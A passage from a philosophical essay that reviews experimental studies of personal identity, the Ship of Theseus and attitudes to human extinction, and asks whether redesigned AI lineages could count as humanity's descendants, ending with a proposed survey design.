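In the stories about Jim, moral change meant getting worse. Tobia (2015) suspected that the direction of a change, as well as its size, might affect people's judgements. *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect* uses the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker who survived when an iron rod went through his head in 1848. His friends said afterwards that he was "no longer Gage". Tobia gave 140 people one of two versions of his story. In one, Phineas is extremely kind before the accident and extremely cruel after it, and in the other he changes from cruel to kind.

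Participants then read that Art thinks Phineas has changed but is still the same person, while Bart thinks Phineas no longer exists and the man after the accident is someone else. On a scale from 1 (strong agreement with Art) to 7 (strong agreement with Bart), the average rating was 2.61 when Phineas improved and 3.26 when he got worse. The amount of change was the same in both versions, so similarity alone cannot explain the difference.

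Tobia found the same pattern with one of Parfit's examples. A young Russian socialist will inherit large estates and plans to give the land to the peasants. He fears losing his ideals, so he signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later asks her to. In middle age, he asks her to revoke it. In Tobia's reversed version, the young man wants to keep the land and the older man wants to give it away. Another 140 people saw more of a break when the ideals faded (3.63) than when the man became generous (2.85).

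These averages are all below 4, so participants generally leaned towards saying that the man was still the same person, even after he had become cruel. The effect is also modest. An experiment with about 70 people reading each version has slightly less than a 60 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size Tobia found in the Gage case, so it would be worth repeating with larger groups.

If the effect is real, it matters for B, because people disagree about what counts as an improvement. Suppose a redesign removes the capacity for boredom. The company may call this an upgrade and regard the next version as the same lineage at its best, while Ada may see a loss and feel that the lineage has ended, even if both know the same facts about the redesign. A company could also make its machines seem more like humanity's heirs just by describing every change as progress.

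The effect can produce odd results over several steps. Tobia discusses the novel *Flowers for Algernon*, in which an operation makes Charlie, a man with a mental disability, exceptionally intelligent, but the gain then fades. Readers tend to regard Charlie after the operation as the same man but his later decline as a kind of death, even though he ends up very like he was at the beginning. If we judged lineages this way, and a machine lineage drifted away from Ada's values into a form we came to admire, it might seem to end when it returned to her values.

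Tobia sees two ways to interpret the effect. The direction of a change may have nothing to do with identity, in which case these judgements are a poor guide to it, or it may be part of what identity consists in, in which case people are right to take it into account. The experiments can't settle which is right, because both interpretations predict the same answers.

People can also say that someone has become a different person without ending their relationship with him. Tobia remarks that even if the older Russian is a different person, we confidently say that the young man's wife is still the older man's wife. A mother might say that her son is no longer the boy she knew and still visit him every week. So people's judgements about identity do not directly show whom they regard as their own.

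### A rowboat with new planks

A machine lineage replaces its parts as well as its traits. In the puzzle of the Ship of Theseus, workers replace every plank of a ship one at a time, and someone later builds a second ship from the old planks. Philosophers have disagreed about which ship is the original. For *The Ship of Theseus Puzzle*, Rose, Machery and colleagues asked 2,722 people in 22 countries a version of this question.

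In the story Rose and colleagues used, John built a rowboat called Drifter thirty years ago and has since replaced all its planks. He kept the old planks, and last month he used them to build a second boat from his original plans. He has promised to lend Drifter to two friends, who disagree about which boat it is. Andy thinks it is the one made of the original planks. Suzy thinks it is the repaired one, because its new parts are "just the result of normal maintenance". Participants had to agree with one of them. After Rose and colleagues excluded people who had misunderstood the story, 64 per cent of the remaining 2,426 agreed with Suzy.

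The answers varied by place. In Italy, 82 per cent chose the repaired boat, while people in Mongolia were evenly divided. Among the Nasa, an indigenous people of Colombia, 71 per cent chose the boat made of the original planks, but only 56 people took part. Participants on both sides were, on average, about 79 per cent certain of their answers. People who did better on a short test of reflective thinking were more evenly divided. Of those who got every question wrong, 76 per cent chose the repaired boat, compared with 58 per cent of those who got them all right.

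Rose and colleagues concluded that people everywhere are drawn to two criteria, continuity of form and continuity of material. Campdelacreu, García-Moya and colleagues, in *How to Test the Ship of Theseus*, doubt that the tests support this. *Two Ships of Theseus* summarises their objection by saying that the data show disagreement between people but do not show that any one person feels torn. The objection seems right, because a split of 64 to 36 could arise if each person used just one criterion, and participants' high certainty does not suggest much inner conflict.

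The result supports the idea that a thing can survive the loss of all its original material, much as Ada's descendants can remain her descendants after losing all her DNA. It does not carry over easily to B, because John's repairs kept the boat's design the same, while B's design keeps changing. A closer parallel would be a rowboat that got an engine, then a cabin, and ended up as a ferry. People also had to choose a single boat, since only one can be Drifter, but Ada can have more than one successor.

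### The end of humanity and replacement by AI

Unlike the experiments above, *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) is about humanity as a whole. It surveyed 2,507 people from the British public, the American public and British students. Participants thought that people should prevent human extinction. But most did not think extinction would be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that nearly wiped out humanity but allowed it to recover. More participants thought extinction uniquely bad when asked about an animal species instead of humans.

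Both catastrophes kill an enormous number of people, and those deaths may dominate the answers even if people also care whether the human line continues. With animals, people may find it easier to set aside the individual deaths and consider the loss of the species. The best test of concern for the line itself would be to ask about a future in which humanity ends without anyone dying early, either with or without successors. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, have since studied how bad, likely and important people think extinction is. People answering a question about extinction could still be imagining either an empty planet or one with thriving machines.

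Recent polls about AI cover whether to create it and how much control it should have. A University of Wisconsin–Madison report (July 2026) found that 49.5 per cent of Americans disagreed that it would be wrong to create AI regardless of the potential benefits. Only 35.6 per cent agreed that, given the potential benefits, it would be irresponsible *not* to create it. These answers are consistent, because someone can think creating AI is permissible without thinking it is a duty. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72 per cent of American adults have used a major AI tool, but fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on matters such as hiring, loans or parole. People who don't trust AI to grant a loan would probably not want it to inherit the planet, but this is a guess, because someone might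 not want today's AI to make such decisions and still welcome wiser machines in a thousand years.

We can't infer what AI researchers in general think from those who publicly support succession. The New York symposium on worthy successors that Vox described was by invitation only, and even there, former congressman Brad Carson argued that AI should remain a tool for human flourishing.

A survey about replacement would have to choose its words carefully. Each of these questions could describe B:

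- Would it be acceptable for AI to replace humanity?
- Would it be acceptable for people to choose freely to have no more children, if happy and conscious machines carried on after them?
- Would it be acceptable for a company's machines to take over the land and energy that your great-grandchildren would need?

Many people would probably say yes to the second question and no to the third, so a single percentage for "public acceptance of replacement" would mean very little without the exact question.

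### Whether popular opinion gives Ada a reason

Good survey data would bear directly on one kind of argument about what people ought to do. If loyalty to the people now alive means giving weight to their wish for human descendants, it matters how many of them have that wish and how strongly. Philosophers who appeal to common sense also need to know what people commonly think, and Tobia's experiments show how easily philosophers can misidentify what their examples depend on.

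But a majority view cannot settle most of the arguments about successors. To learn whether a preference is justified, we have to consider the reasons for it. If Ada's reasons depended on the majority view around her, they might change when she moved from Italy to Colombia. Her willingness to suffer more for a sister than for a cousin would not show that her sister has a stronger claim. People also do more for attractive strangers than for plain ones, and few would defend this if it were pointed out to them.

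### An experiment about candidate B

None of the studies above presents people with a lineage that others built and then redesigned many times. A researcher could do so by describing 16 groups of future beings, all of them conscious and equally happy. The descriptions would combine four origins with two levels of agreement in values and two amounts of redesign:

- **Origin:** the participant's own family, machines that the participant helped to build, machines that strangers built and trained partly on writing like the participant's, or a civilisation that arose elsewhere.
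- **Values:** the beings share most of what the participant cares about, or very little of it.
- **Redesign:** the lineage has gone through one redesign, or a hundred.

Participants would first say whether they considered each group their descendants. They would then divide an imaginary £100 between that group and equally happy strangers with no connection to the participant. A participant with only impartial reasons should have no preference, so an average gift to the group of more than £50 would be a sign of partiality. Asking both questions would separate whom people call descendants from whom they want to help.

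Each participant should judge all 16 groups, because averages across people can hide how individuals think. Suppose one person favours only her family, another favours only those who share her values, and a third gives some weight to both. Their gifts might look like this:

| Future beings | Family only | Values only | Average of these two people | Some weight to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family, shared values | £80 | £80 | £80 | £80 |
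| Family, different values | £80 | £50 | £65 | £65 |
| Unrelated, shared values | £50 | £80 | £65 | £65 |
| Unrelated, different values | £50 | £50 | £50 | £50 |

The last two columns are identical, so averages alone would not show whether the population is divided or everybody uses both criteria. With all 16 answers from each respondent, a researcher could take the respondent's average gift to the eight groups that share his or her values and subtract the average gift to the eight groups that don't. The difference is the weight that the respondent gives to values, and a similar comparison gives the weight of each origin.

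To allow for the effect that Tobia found, half the participants could read that the redesigns made the beings kinder, and the other half that they made them less kind. With about 120 people in each half, the experiment would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the Gage case. The gifts would still have to be imaginary, because nobody can send money to the hundredth version of B. This is a real weakness, since people often say one thing and do another, as Madsen and colleagues point out.

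The most informative comparison for Ada would be between machines that strangers built and the civilisation that arose elsewhere, when both share the participant's values. If people gave the same amount to each, they would be giving no extra weight to the machines' origin in human writing. If they gave more to the machines after one redesign but not after a hundred, even though the values had stayed the same, they would be treating descent as something that matters less after many redesigns.
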